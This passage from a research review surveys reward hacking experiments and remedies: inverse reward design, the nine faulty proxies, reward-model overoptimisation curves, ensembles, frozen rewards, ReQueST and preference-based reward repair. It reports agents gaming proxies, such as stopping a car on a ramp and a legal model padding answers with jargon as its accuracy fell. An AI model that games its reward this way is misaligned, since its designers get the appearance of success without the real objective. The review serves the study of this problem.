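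In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava, but the designer had not considered its value. A second version imitated reward hacking. The robot had two terrain sensors that always agreed during training, so the written reward could rely on either. In the test, one sensor registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. A robot that took the written reward literally could head for the lava if that reward relied on the first sensor, while a robot that treated the written reward as uncertain went to a target that both sensors recognised. Inverse reward design reduced visits to lava in both versions.

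The harder tests gave the robot no label for lava. Each terrain produced a different pattern of 50 numbers, and the designer had only samples of dirt, grass and target, with intended values of 0.1, −0.2 and 1. When the designer fitted a reward formula directly to the 50 numbers, the method avoided lava about as well as in the simple versions. Every method did worse when the designer first trained a classifier to identify the terrain and then assigned rewards to its labels, because the classifier had no category for lava and sometimes labeled it as the target.

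No human designers took part in these experiments. The team drew the written reward at random in the simple versions and chose its values themselves in the harder ones. They also told the robot which training world the designer had used, and the robot could solve that world exactly. Finding the probabilities takes a lot of computation because the robot has to work out what behaviour every other possible written reward would have produced. The team's main shortcut was to compute the behaviour that the written reward produces in training and treat it as β expert demonstrations.

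The method also needs at least one candidate reward that is close to the true one. If the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of the three would express what the designer wants.

### How well the assumption fits real designers

Inverse reward design assumes that the written reward works well in the settings the designer had in mind. Booth and colleagues see their study as support for the approach, because many of the experts' rewards worked in some layouts but not in others. Of the 25 rewards that were valid with food and water in adjacent corners, 11 failed when they were in opposite corners. If the designer had considered only the easier layouts, a robot with that information should treat such a reward as unreliable in the others.

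The driving rewards partly fit this pattern too. Their designers tuned them until the cars drove acceptably in a simulator, so the rewards may have been good enough there. But a robot would need information about what the simulator left out.

The assumption fails when a reward favours the wrong behaviour in the designer's own training world. Five of the 30 experts wrote rewards that were invalid even in the easier layouts, and the humanoid benchmark's reward for walking allowed a robot to hop backwards in the simulation it was written for. Inverse reward design could then infer the wrong objective. For example, the best policy under a reward designed for the opposite-corner layout might be to stand at the water and drink. The method would treat that behaviour as evidence of what the designer wants and shift belief toward objectives that reward drinking. A higher β would make this shift stronger.

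Lowering β makes the robot less confident but still treats the designer's mistakes as random. The experts' mistakes had a common cause, since most experts rated situations one at a time instead of considering totals. A method that modelled this habit might recover more of what they meant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues listed systematic errors and studies with human designers as future work.

In practice, as the tuning experiments show, designers watch a particular algorithm learn and adjust the reward to suit it. The likelihood in "Inverse Reward Design" instead assumes that designers expect a robot to maximise the written reward almost perfectly. The paper's general definition of the problem allows for this kind of tuning, but the robot would have to predict how the algorithm would have behaved under each alternative reward, which could require a full training run for each one.

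*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that, once the true reward is fixed, the proxy doesn't depend on the environment. If so, a robot couldn't use its knowledge of the environment to interpret the proxy, and the method would lose much of its advantage. The experts' rewards were sensitive to the environment in at least one respect, since their validity changed with the layout.

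Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues drop the assumption of near-optimal behaviour and repair the written reward with human comparisons as training goes on.

### Later extensions

A robot that is uncertain about lava could also ask the designer. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the designer answers questions about which of several rewards is best, and the system picks the questions that should reveal most about the true reward. A record of these choices, including choices between flawed rewards, replaces unstructured trial and error. The system updates its probabilities after each answer by the same rule as before. The method did substantially better than original inverse reward design in new test environments, and it could infer more complicated true rewards from questions about simple weighted sums. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023)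 adds planning that favours behaviour whose reward is more certain.

For a chatbot, the closest thing to a written reward is often the user's prompt, which *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* treats as a proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues earlier compared their method to the way people interpret speech. Someone who says that some of the apples are red usually implies that not all of them are, because otherwise they would have said so. Similarly, when a user leaves out a requirement, a coding assistant could infer what they probably had in mind instead of treating everything left out as unimportant.

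A related method for language models starts from behaviour instead of a written reward. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) trained a model to produce less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward. They then compared its outputs with the original model's and inferred a probability distribution over the rewards that could explain the difference. They used the distribution from each batch of examples as the prior for the next, and its spread shrank as they added batches. The remaining uncertainty helped identify prompts on which the inferred reward was unreliable.

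As a final test, the team trained the original model on the average inferred reward, and toxicity fell about as much as it had with the classifier's score. The method recovered a usable version of the training reward, but that reward was the classifier's score. If the classifier had wrongly labeled a dialect as abusive, a successful audit would have recovered that error too.

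## Experiments with a fixed reward and a known true objective

The designers of a chatbot can't measure its true return, so when its proxy reward rises, they don't know how much of the gain is real. Researchers can find out in simulation by choosing one reward to represent the designers' objective, training a policy on a different one, and scoring the result with both. If the proxy stays fixed during training, nobody corrects it when the policy finds a flaw, so the experiment shows what happens when a policy maximises that reward.

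### Nine faulty proxies

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty proxies for four simulations: self-driving cars in traffic, lockdowns in a pandemic, insulin doses for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid, in which the player flies a plane along a river. For each proxy, they trained policies with neural networks of many sizes. The largest had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the smallest.

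| Simulation | Fault in the proxy | Did larger networks earn less true reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes, suddenly |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | No |
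| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk in place of total cost | Yes, gradually |

Larger networks generally collected more proxy reward. With five of the nine proxies, they also collected less true reward, and in four of those five cases the true reward dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size. When the proxy was average speed, for example, small networks learned to slow the highway traffic slightly so that a self-driving car could merge, while larger ones learned to stop the car on the ramp. Laidlaw and colleagues later used this same behavior to test their penalty. The small networks' results gave little warning of the change, so Pan and colleagues caution against relying on trends to predict when reward hacking will start.

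In the diabetes simulation, the true reward was the expected cost to a patient with little money. The team priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit cost as much as about 4,200 units. Larger networks made emergencies less likely but used so much insulin that the total cost rose. Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on whose objective the true reward represents. Laidlaw and colleagues used health as the true reward in their version, and by that standard the higher doses might have been a success.

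A proxy marked "no" in the table can still be unsafe. In Riverraid, larger networks did no harm when the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, but longer training on the same kind of proxy first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In traffic, giving the policy finer control over acceleration reduced the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

Most of the proxies would also have passed a simple correlation check. In all but one of the cases that Pan and colleagues tested, the proxy and true rewards correlated positively, even for policies at the end of training. The team then tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. They measured how often a detector rated a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, where guessing gives 50%. One detector scored 88% in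 the pandemic simulation but 57% on a traffic task, and every detector fell below 60% on at least one task.

The team wrote these proxies to be faulty, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often proxies fail in practice. The study's more general lesson is that a proxy can work well for a weak agent and fail for a stronger one.

### A reward model in place of people

To measure the same gap for a learned reward, researchers would need people to judge a huge number of outputs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. They labelled whichever reply in a pair the gold model scored higher as the preferred one. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, usually 90,000 of them.

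The team optimised replies against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n selection, in which the policy writes n replies and the researchers keep the one that the proxy scores highest. This involves no training, but it still shifts the distribution of replies, and its KL divergence from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score follows these curves:

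Best-of-n selection: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The numbers a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, a determines the early gain and b the later decline.

Take the best-of-n curve with a = 1 and b = 0.25, which are round numbers chosen for illustration:

| Replies (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
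| 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |

The slope of the curve is a − 2bd, so the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), or 2, where the gain is a²/(4b), or 1. Past that point the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls, and the reply with the highest proxy score out of 22,000 is no better on the gold score than the one chosen the same way out of 6. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls more gently, because log d grows more slowly than d. In the experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection to reach the same proxy score, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimised.

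Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with n up to 1,000. When they extended the experiment to 60,000 replies, the formula predicted the outcome well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality and found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. A quadratic in d fitted those results about equally well, so the evidence that quality rises and then falls is better than the evidence for the exact formula.

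One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 replies, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and that reply had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 1,000, the proxy's top reply was a description of a tornado, which had a higher proxy score than the sponge answer but a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55, above the sponge answer's 0.48.

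Most people would presumably prefer the sponge. The experiment measures only how far a proxy departs from the gold model, so it misses any difference between the gold model and what people prefer. Gao, posting on a forum as leogao, wrote that the mismatch between labels and what people intend is plausibly most of the difficulty in getting a training objective right.

### Data, model size and the KL penalty

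With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies in this study did little better than guessing. Beyond that, more data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. Using four times as many different comparisons helped substantially, but going through the same data four times brought no improvement.

Larger reward models also helped. In reinforcement learning, the gain coefficient a stayed nearly the same for reward models of every size, while the decline coefficient b shrank smoothly as they grew. Random errors in the proxy would only have slowed the gains, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to distribution shift, which larger reward models seem to handle better.

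The larger policy did not overoptimise more. The team compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This seems to conflict with the results of Pan and colleagues, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Both policies were already competent language models when the experiment began, whereas the policies in the traffic and Riverraid experiments had to learn their tasks from the proxy.

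With a KL penalty, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but the same gold score as it did without the penalty. The penalty's effect on the gold score was like that of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues were less confident of this result than of the others, because it appeared to depend on the training settings.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured the effect of the amount of training data, using more recent models. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They generated 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts, then recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n selection reached with each proxy. This peak rose in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

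This growth is very slow. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) from 2.53 to 3.55. On the fitted curve, a second improvement of the same size would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. On a curve in plain log M, which fits almost as well, it would take 150 million, which is still hardly affordable.

Aouad and colleagues also proved a limit in a simplified model where the true rewards of replies are independent draws from a bell curve. Up to constant factors, the gain can't exceed either √(log M), where M is the amount of data, or the square root of the KL divergence. More optimisation therefore stops helping unless designers also collect more data, and the amount needed grows exponentially with the divergence. The experiments selected or reweighted replies from a fixed policy, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning on the same proxies would follow the same curve.

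### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, a policy should find it harder to exploit several at once. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with groups of five, known as ensembles. All five reward models learned from the same comparisons. They differed only in the starting values of their final layer and the order in which they saw the data. The team combined their scores in three ways:

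- the mean
- the lowest score
- the mean minus a penalty, λ times the variance of the scores

Suppose all five models give reply A a score of 2, while reply B gets 1, 1, 1, 1 and 9. B has the higher mean, 2.6, because one model overrates it. Taking the lowest score favours A, by 2 to 1. Penalising variance also favours A. The variance of B's scores is 10.24, so with λ = 0.1 its penalised score is about 1.6, while A's stays at 2 because its scores don't vary.

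Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters and proxies with up to 1.3 billion. In some runs they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human judges. They saw no overoptimisation in best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 replies when they used the lowest score or the variance penalty. The final gold score was up to about 75% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were noisy, and up to about 30% higher with clean labels. Using the mean score still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy.

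In reinforcement learning, using the lowest score from several reward models or penalising variance among their scores reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final score. Four or five reward models were enough to get most of the benefit. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced the computation needed by giving one reward model three output layers, which also limited the decline in gold score.

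Ensembles can't correct a mistake that all their members make. If every reward model overrates long replies by the same amount, the lowest score is inflated too and the variance doesn't rise. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found several forms of reward hacking that persisted for this reason. Ensembles worked better when their members had separate pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, than when they differed only in later training. But even separately pretrained members shared some errors.

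*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* fits this result, proving that as an ensemble grows, the policy approaches the one that the members' average reward would produce. That is the policy the designers want if the members' errors cancel, but if the members share a bias, adding more of them only reproduces it more exactly. For example, five reward models trained on the robot hand's videos would presumably all have given the sham grasp a high reward.

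### Training a new policy on a frozen reward

If a learned reward captures what the designers want, it should work for policies other than the one trained alongside it. Another team should be able to train a new policy from scratch on the finished reward model and get the intended behaviour.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) ran this test on nine games. The team first trained an agent and a reward model together, using expert demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons between clips. A program made each comparison by preferring the clip that scored more points in the game, so the labels contained no human mistakes about the objective. The team then froze the reward model from the most successful run of each game and trained a new agent on it.

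The new agent, trained with a frozen reward model, did not do significantly better than the original agents in any game, although a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse because it learned to exploit the reward model, a failure that Leike and colleagues acknowledged in their case for learned rewards. These reward models had fitted their comparisons well, and each had helped to train a successful agent. During that earlier training, new comparisons had penalised exploits as they appeared, but the frozen models received no such corrections.

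In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) looked for the causes. One experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated robot that earns reward for running forward with little effort. The team collected 2,000 comparisons in every run but varied how long the original agent trained, from 1 million to 8 million steps. Over 50 retraining runs for each setting, longer training improved the original agent but made the resulting reward models worse at training new agents.

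McKinney and colleagues suspect that a well-trained agent mostly produces good running, so the comparisons include few of the clumsy movements a new agent starts with. If so, this failure may differ from the one in Atari, where agents earned a high learned reward for bad play because the reward did not match the objective. The HalfCheetah reward models may still have ranked good running highest but given a new agent too little guidance to learn it. Similarly, some rewards for Hungry Thirsty favoured the right policy but suited only some algorithms.

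A second experiment showed more clearly how the learned reward goes wrong. An agent in a two-room grid earned reward for staying in one of the rooms. It seldom visited the other room, so the reward model had little data about it and sometimes gave squares there a very high reward. Some of the new agents ended up with almost no true reward, though about as many did better than the originals. When the team averaged five reward models, these mistakenly high rewards shrank and every new agent did at least as well as its original. The original agents performed about the same with one reward model or five, so a researcher who looked only at them would have missed the difference.

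McKinney and colleagues conclude that a method whose reward works only for the original agent has really learned a policy rather than a reward, with the reward as a training aid. That may be enough for designers who plan to keep the agent and discard the reward model, but not for anyone who wants to reuse the reward with a stronger algorithm or in another setting. In one of the small grid environments in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), a learned reward closely matched the true one in its training environment but relied on a different cue. In a changed environment, it would have led an agent to an object that destroyed the goal.

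Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a new agent might not happen to find a loophole. These experiments also used games and simple simulations, and McKinney and colleagues warn that the remedies that worked there may not work at a larger scale.

### Frozen rewards and current language models

Language models in 2026 still learn to exploit fixed proxies. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained for legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, its proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while its accuracy on a small test set fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger set of 320 examples, 141 of its answers went from right before training to wrong after it, and only 4 went from wrong to right. Its answers also became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

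*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports the closest recent counterpart to the retraining test. Its reward models are language models that read two stories and write which is better. The team trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on votes for stories on Reddit, and it agreed with 79% of held-out votes. They then trained smaller judges, of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to predict the gold judge's choices. Each smaller judge stayed frozen while a policy wrote new pairs of stories and learned from the judge's preferences.

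Some of the small judges gave only a verdict, and others wrote out their reasoning first. At every size, the judges that reasoned were more accurate on a fixed set of stories. But in seven of eight matched settings, training with the verdict-only judge produced the policy with the higher peak rating from the gold judge. The average advantage was 126 Elo points, which in chess would mean winning about two games in three. Only five of the eight differences were clearly larger than the uncertainty in the ratings.

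More training could also make a judge more accurate but worse at training a policy. One reasoning judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 training steps to 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version trained the better policy, so a designer choosing by test accuracy alone would have picked the wrong one. This supports the earlier proofs that low average error on a fixed dataset doesn't guarantee a good policy.

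Larger judges generally helped, even when they were bigger than the policy. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, the best judge had 14 billion parameters. Larger policies reached higher peaks, but they also began to decline sooner when the size of the reasoning judge was fixed. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion one at about step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best when the recorded training ended at about step 460. This pattern is closer to the results of Pan and colleagues than to those of Gao and colleagues, but Raychev and colleagues did not establish its cause.

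All of these rankings depend on the gold judge, whose ratings did not reflect at least one thing most readers would care about. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a highly rated policy began with the same line. The team also had a different, much larger language model compare the best stories from the two types of training in two settings. It picked those from the verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split. The gold judge also gives only a verdict, so some of the advantage it found may come from preferences it shares with the small verdict-only judges.

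## Experiments that correct the reward as agents explore

When an agent exploits a frozen reward, the obvious remedy is to show people the new behaviour, ask them to judge it, and refit the reward to their judgments. Researchers have tried this in games, simulated robots and control tasks, where they can measure the true reward.

### Feedback during training and feedback beforehand

Christiano and colleagues tested how much the timing of feedback matters. In their normal method, people compare clips of the agent's latest behaviour throughout training, and the number of comparisons requested per step roughly halves each time the length of training doubles. They tested this against a version that gathered all the comparisons at the start of training.

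Both versions normally used 700 comparisons for the simulated robots and 5,500 for the Atari games. A program made each comparison by choosing the clip with the higher true reward.

Agents that received all their feedback at the start did poorly. In Pong, a table-tennis game in which a player scores when the opponent misses the ball, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, probably because an untrained agent misses constantly and rarely scores, so its clips mostly show lost points. The program that judged the clips made no mistakes, so the failure came from the set of clips it was given.

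Ibarz and colleagues found that new agents exploited frozen reward models in Atari games. They found no persistent reward hacking when feedback continued, though in some cases the game score still dropped for a while as the learned reward rose, especially when some labels were wrong.

Continuing feedback works less well if the judgments are misguided. When Ibarz and colleagues replaced the program with human contractors, the agents did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. They meant to encourage the agent, but their choices created what the team calls "reward pits", where the agent kept repeating fruitless movements because they earned reward.

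### Judging imagined behaviour before deployment

With this kind of feedback, the agent has to carry out an exploit before anyone can correct it. That is harmless in an Atari game but could do harm in a real car. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) proposed having people judge simulated behaviour that the agent has not carried out.

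Their method, ReQueST, first trains a neural network to predict what happens after each action, using data from random exploration. It then uses this network to generate short sequences of behaviour of four kinds:

- sequences on which several reward models disagree most
- sequences with the highest predicted reward, which expose behaviour that the reward models overrate
- sequences with the lowest predicted reward, which show whether the models have the right idea of danger
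- sequences unlike any that the user has already judged

The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the reward models are retrained on the labels. This repeats until the user is satisfied with their predictions. An agent starts acting on the learned reward only after that.

Each sequence τ maximises

J(τ) + λ · log p(τ)

Here J measures one of the four qualities and p is the probability that the prediction network gives to the sequence. A high λ keeps the sequences realistic, and a λ of zero allows ones that could never happen. The method did best in a car-racing game when it generated only realistic sequences, but it needed unrealistic ones in a navigation task.

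In the navigation task, an agent on a square map has to reach a goal near the lower left while avoiding a trap in the upper right. It starts in the lower left corner during training but in the upper right corner during the test. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two methods in which the user answered questions only about places the agent had visited.

ReQueST reduced false positives, in which the reward model classified a neutral or unsafe place as good, until they were rare. The reward models from the other two methods wrongly treated going further up and to the right, past the goal, as good. In the test, the agents trained with those methods never reached the goal and fell into the trap 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe place, and its agent never entered the trap.

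The task was designed to favour ReQueST, because an agent starting in the lower left corner would rarely come across the trap. A simpler method that used questions about random places from the whole map also learned the task, though it needed more questions. Much of ReQueST's advantage in this task therefore came from using questions that could cover any place on the map. The choice of questions made a bigger difference in the racing game, where ReQueST clearly outperformed a method that used random imagined sequences.

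The users in these experiments were programs with access to the true reward. Real users might struggle to label strange imagined scenes. The random exploration at the start can also take the agent into unsafe states. Designers could reuse the resulting prediction network for many tasks, or train it on recordings of safe experts and past accidents instead of random exploration.

### Repairing a written reward

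ReQueST learns the whole reward from labels, but designers often have a written reward that is right about most behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep that reward and learn a correction to it. They call the method Preference-Based Reward Repair. For a step from state s to state s′ by action a, it assumes

true reward(s, a, s′) = written proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

Any true reward equals the proxy plus some correction g, so the equation doesn't restrict what the true reward can be. The method relies on g being easier to learn than a complete reward, because the proxy may be wrong about only a few kinds of step. Inverse reward design also treats a written reward as informative but fallible. It responds by planning cautiously, whereas this method collects new judgments.

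The correction, a neural network, starts at zero. In each round, a policy trains on the current reward, and a judge compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy. The correction then trains on all the comparisons so far, with this loss:

L(g) = L_pref + λ₁ · L⁺ + λ₂ · L⁻

- L_pref is the usual penalty for failing to predict the judge's choices, calculated for the proxy plus the correction.
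- L⁺ covers pairs that the original proxy ranked correctly. It is the average of g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)², where g(τ) is the total discounted correction over a run τ. It discourages any change to either run's reward.
- L⁻ covers pairs that the original proxy ranked wrongly. It is the average of g(τ)² for the preferred run only, so it discourages changing that run's reward but leaves the other run's free to change.

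### One repair round in the traffic task

In the traffic simulation, for example, the written reward is again average speed and the true reward reflects commute times. The reference policy imitates a few demonstrations from a model of human driving.

In the first round, the correction is zero, so the policy is rewarded only for average speed and learns to block the on-ramp. The system then records 19 runs of this policy and 19 runs of the reference policy, each 300 steps long. Pairing every run of one with every run of the other gives 361 comparisons.

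Take one pair, with invented numbers. The run with the blocked ramp earns 10 under the written reward and the ordinary run earns 6, but the judge prefers the ordinary run because its commutes are shorter. For the repaired reward to favour the ordinary run by 1 point, the correction has to shift the gap by 5. It could do this in two ways:

| Correction | Blocked run | Ordinary run | L_pref | L⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
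| Raise the ordinary run by 5 | 10 | 11 | 0.31 | 25 |
| Lower the blocked run by 5 | 5 | 6 | 0.31 | 0 |

Both corrections predict the judge's choice equally well, but only the first incurs the L⁻ penalty, so training favours the second. Lowering the reward for steps that both runs share would also change the ordinary run's total, so the correction with the smallest penalty applies to steps that occur only in the blocked run, such as holding cars on the ramp.

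A new policy then trains on the repaired reward, starting again from the reference policy. If it finds another way to raise average speed while making commutes worse, the next 361 comparisons should reveal it.

### Why the method lowers rewards instead of raising them

The reason for preferring reductions is that many written rewards fail by being too generous to some behaviour, as with the targets in CoastRunners. Reducing the reward for an exploit leaves other promising behaviour untouched, so the policy goes on to try it. Another invented example has four possible behaviours:

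| Behaviour | Written reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 6 |
| Reference policy | 3 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 9 |

The policy starts with A. The judge prefers the reference policy, so the correction lowers A's reward below 3, and the policy moves on to B. Without C, one comparison would be enough to find the best behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proved that in a case like this with n options, comparing random pairs takes n/2 comparisons on average, or 50 if n is 100.

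Raising the reference policy's reward to 11 would also have fitted the comparison, but it would have made the policy copy the reference. Something similar happened in the tomato-watering grid world when the team removed L⁺ and L⁻. The reference policy visited only three tomatoes, and the trained policy learned to value those three and did not explore the rest.

The example also shows how the method can get stuck. Once the policy reaches B, the judge prefers B to the reference policy and the written reward also ranks it higher, so L⁺ discourages any further change. The policy never tries C, which the written reward scores far too low. To reduce this problem, the method gives L⁺ and L⁻ less weight as correctly ranked pairs accumulate. The team tested the method on written rewards that undervalued good behaviour, and it still beat the alternatives. In the tomato task, however, it needed more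 comparisons than with a reward that scored behaviour too high.

### Results in four simulations

The team used four simulations from earlier tests of reward hacking, three of them from Pan and colleagues' study of nine proxy rewards.

| Simulation | Flaw in the written reward | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Imitates a model of human driving | 361 |
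| Pandemic | Political cost of lockdowns left out | Imitates real governments' measures | 6,241 |
| Diabetes | Cost of treatment put ahead of health | Imitates a standard insulin controller | 1,521 |
| Tomato watering | Reward for standing where all tomatoes look watered | Waters only some of the tomatoes | 361 |

The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch, correcting the written reward without the special loss or the fixed comparisons with a reference policy, and keeping the written reward but penalising distance from the reference policy, as Laidlaw and colleagues do. After two repairs, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' method did much better than all of them in every simulation except traffic, where it matched learning from scratch. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative in all four simulations, and its policies outperformed the reference policies.

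The team later ran more trials, bringing the total to nine per method in each simulation. The method significantly outperformed every alternative in at least one round in three of the simulations, but not in traffic. The traffic task clearly illustrates how a repair works but provides the weakest evidence that this kind of repair is better than ordinary RLHF.

The tomato task showed why the choice of comparisons matters. One alternative used 1,800 comparisons to learn a reward from scratch, and the run that visited more tomato squares was always preferred. Its reward model therefore gave reward for being on a tomato square, and the policy stayed on one, even though the true reward counts only the first visit to each square.

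Another alternative corrected the written reward using only the agent's own runs. Every run headed for the sprinkler, a square from which every tomato appears watered. The judge preferred the runs that passed more tomatoes on the way, so the correction raised the reward for those tomatoes and the agent never explored the rest of the grid. Comparisons with the reference policy would have shown that the agent could do better than going to the sprinkler.

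The reference policy does not have to be good. When the team used a randomly initialised one, the results hardly changed. But the written reward has to contain some information about the task. When the team replaced it with a random neural network in the tomato task, the method did not reach near-optimal performance. The team concluded that learning from scratch would probably be better in such cases.

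A program generated every preference in these experiments from the true reward, adding random errors according to the Bradley-Terry formula. The team used no human labellers because it judged that hiring enough experts would have been too expensive. In the pandemic task, a human judge would have to compare more than 6,000 pairs of complete simulations in each round.

In the tomato task, the method tolerated slightly noisier preferences but did worse with twice the noise, enough to lower the accuracy of a comparison from, say, 90% to 75%. This test covers only random errors, not a mistake that all the judges share, like the one the robot hand's evaluators made.

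### What the guarantee assumes

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also proved that when two successive rounds produce the same policy, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy by the true reward. In that case, the latest correction was fitted to comparisons between these two policies. The new policy is optimal for the repaired reward, so its runs never score below the reference policy's under that reward. If the repaired reward also matches every comparison, the judge can't have ranked the new policy's runs lower either.

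The proof requires the following:

- The judge never makes a mistake, and ranks runs by how far their actions fell short of the best possible ones, not by the total reward they earned.
- The comparisons cover every run that either policy could produce.
- The repaired reward agrees with all of these comparisons.
- Training finds the best policy for the repaired reward.
- The weights on L⁺ and L⁻ eventually shrink to zero.

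The experiments did not meet the first two conditions. The simulated judge made random errors and ranked runs by total reward, and the system sampled between 19 and 79 runs from each policy. The proof therefore helps explain why the method might work, but its guarantee does not cover the policies in the experiments. The guarantee is also only that the method will match the reference policy, which means very little when that policy is random.

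A second theorem covers a version of the method with an added exploration rule. If a run's return is a weighted sum of known features, the total regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T. Running four times as many rounds therefore only about doubles the total regret, which halves the average regret per round. The team left the exploration rule out of the four main simulations because it would have been too hard to compute, and tested it only in three small random environments with six states each.

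### When longer training undoes the repair

McKinney and colleagues had found that some learned rewards worked for the original agent but failed to train new ones. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore froze their repaired rewards and trained new policies on them in the traffic, pandemic and diabetes simulations. The new policies came close to the best achievable performance in all three.

The team then trained these policies for longer than during the repair. The results stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic simulations, but eventually became worse again in the diabetes simulation. The comparisons had covered only policies that the normal amount of training could produce, so longer training could presumably lead to behaviour that no one had judged.

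The team recommends training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair, which limits how far anyone should optimise a repaired reward. Designers could instead collect another round of comparisons after longer training, but they would first have to notice the decline, which the team could see only because they knew the true reward.

### Blocking updates instead of revising the reward

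New reward data can be misleading, for instance if a sensor fails and starts reporting high rewards. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, therefore take the opposite approach. Their system does not learn from experience that would lead to worse behaviour, as judged by its current estimate of what is valuable.

The system first learns from data that contain no reward hacking. Afterwards, each new piece of experience consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. If the reward is close to what the current reward model predicted, the system accepts the experience. Otherwise, it runs a check:

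1. It makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps, but only one of them on the new experience.
2. It simulates the behaviour of both copies and scores it with the current reward model, plus an estimate of the reward that would come later.
3. It accepts the experience if the copy that trained on it scores at least as well as the other one. If not, it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

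In one grid world, the task is to move a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom gives a spurious 5 points and leads the agent to move the box down. The copy of the agent that trains on this bonus keeps returning to the cell. The current reward model was learned from data without the bonus, so it gives that copy a lower score, and the system discards the experience. When the team placed the bonus where it didn't interfere with the task, the system accepted it.

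Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four grid worlds and three simulated robots to which they had added false sources of reward. Agents trained with it performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward, while ordinary agents learned to exploit the false rewards. Training the robots took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual.

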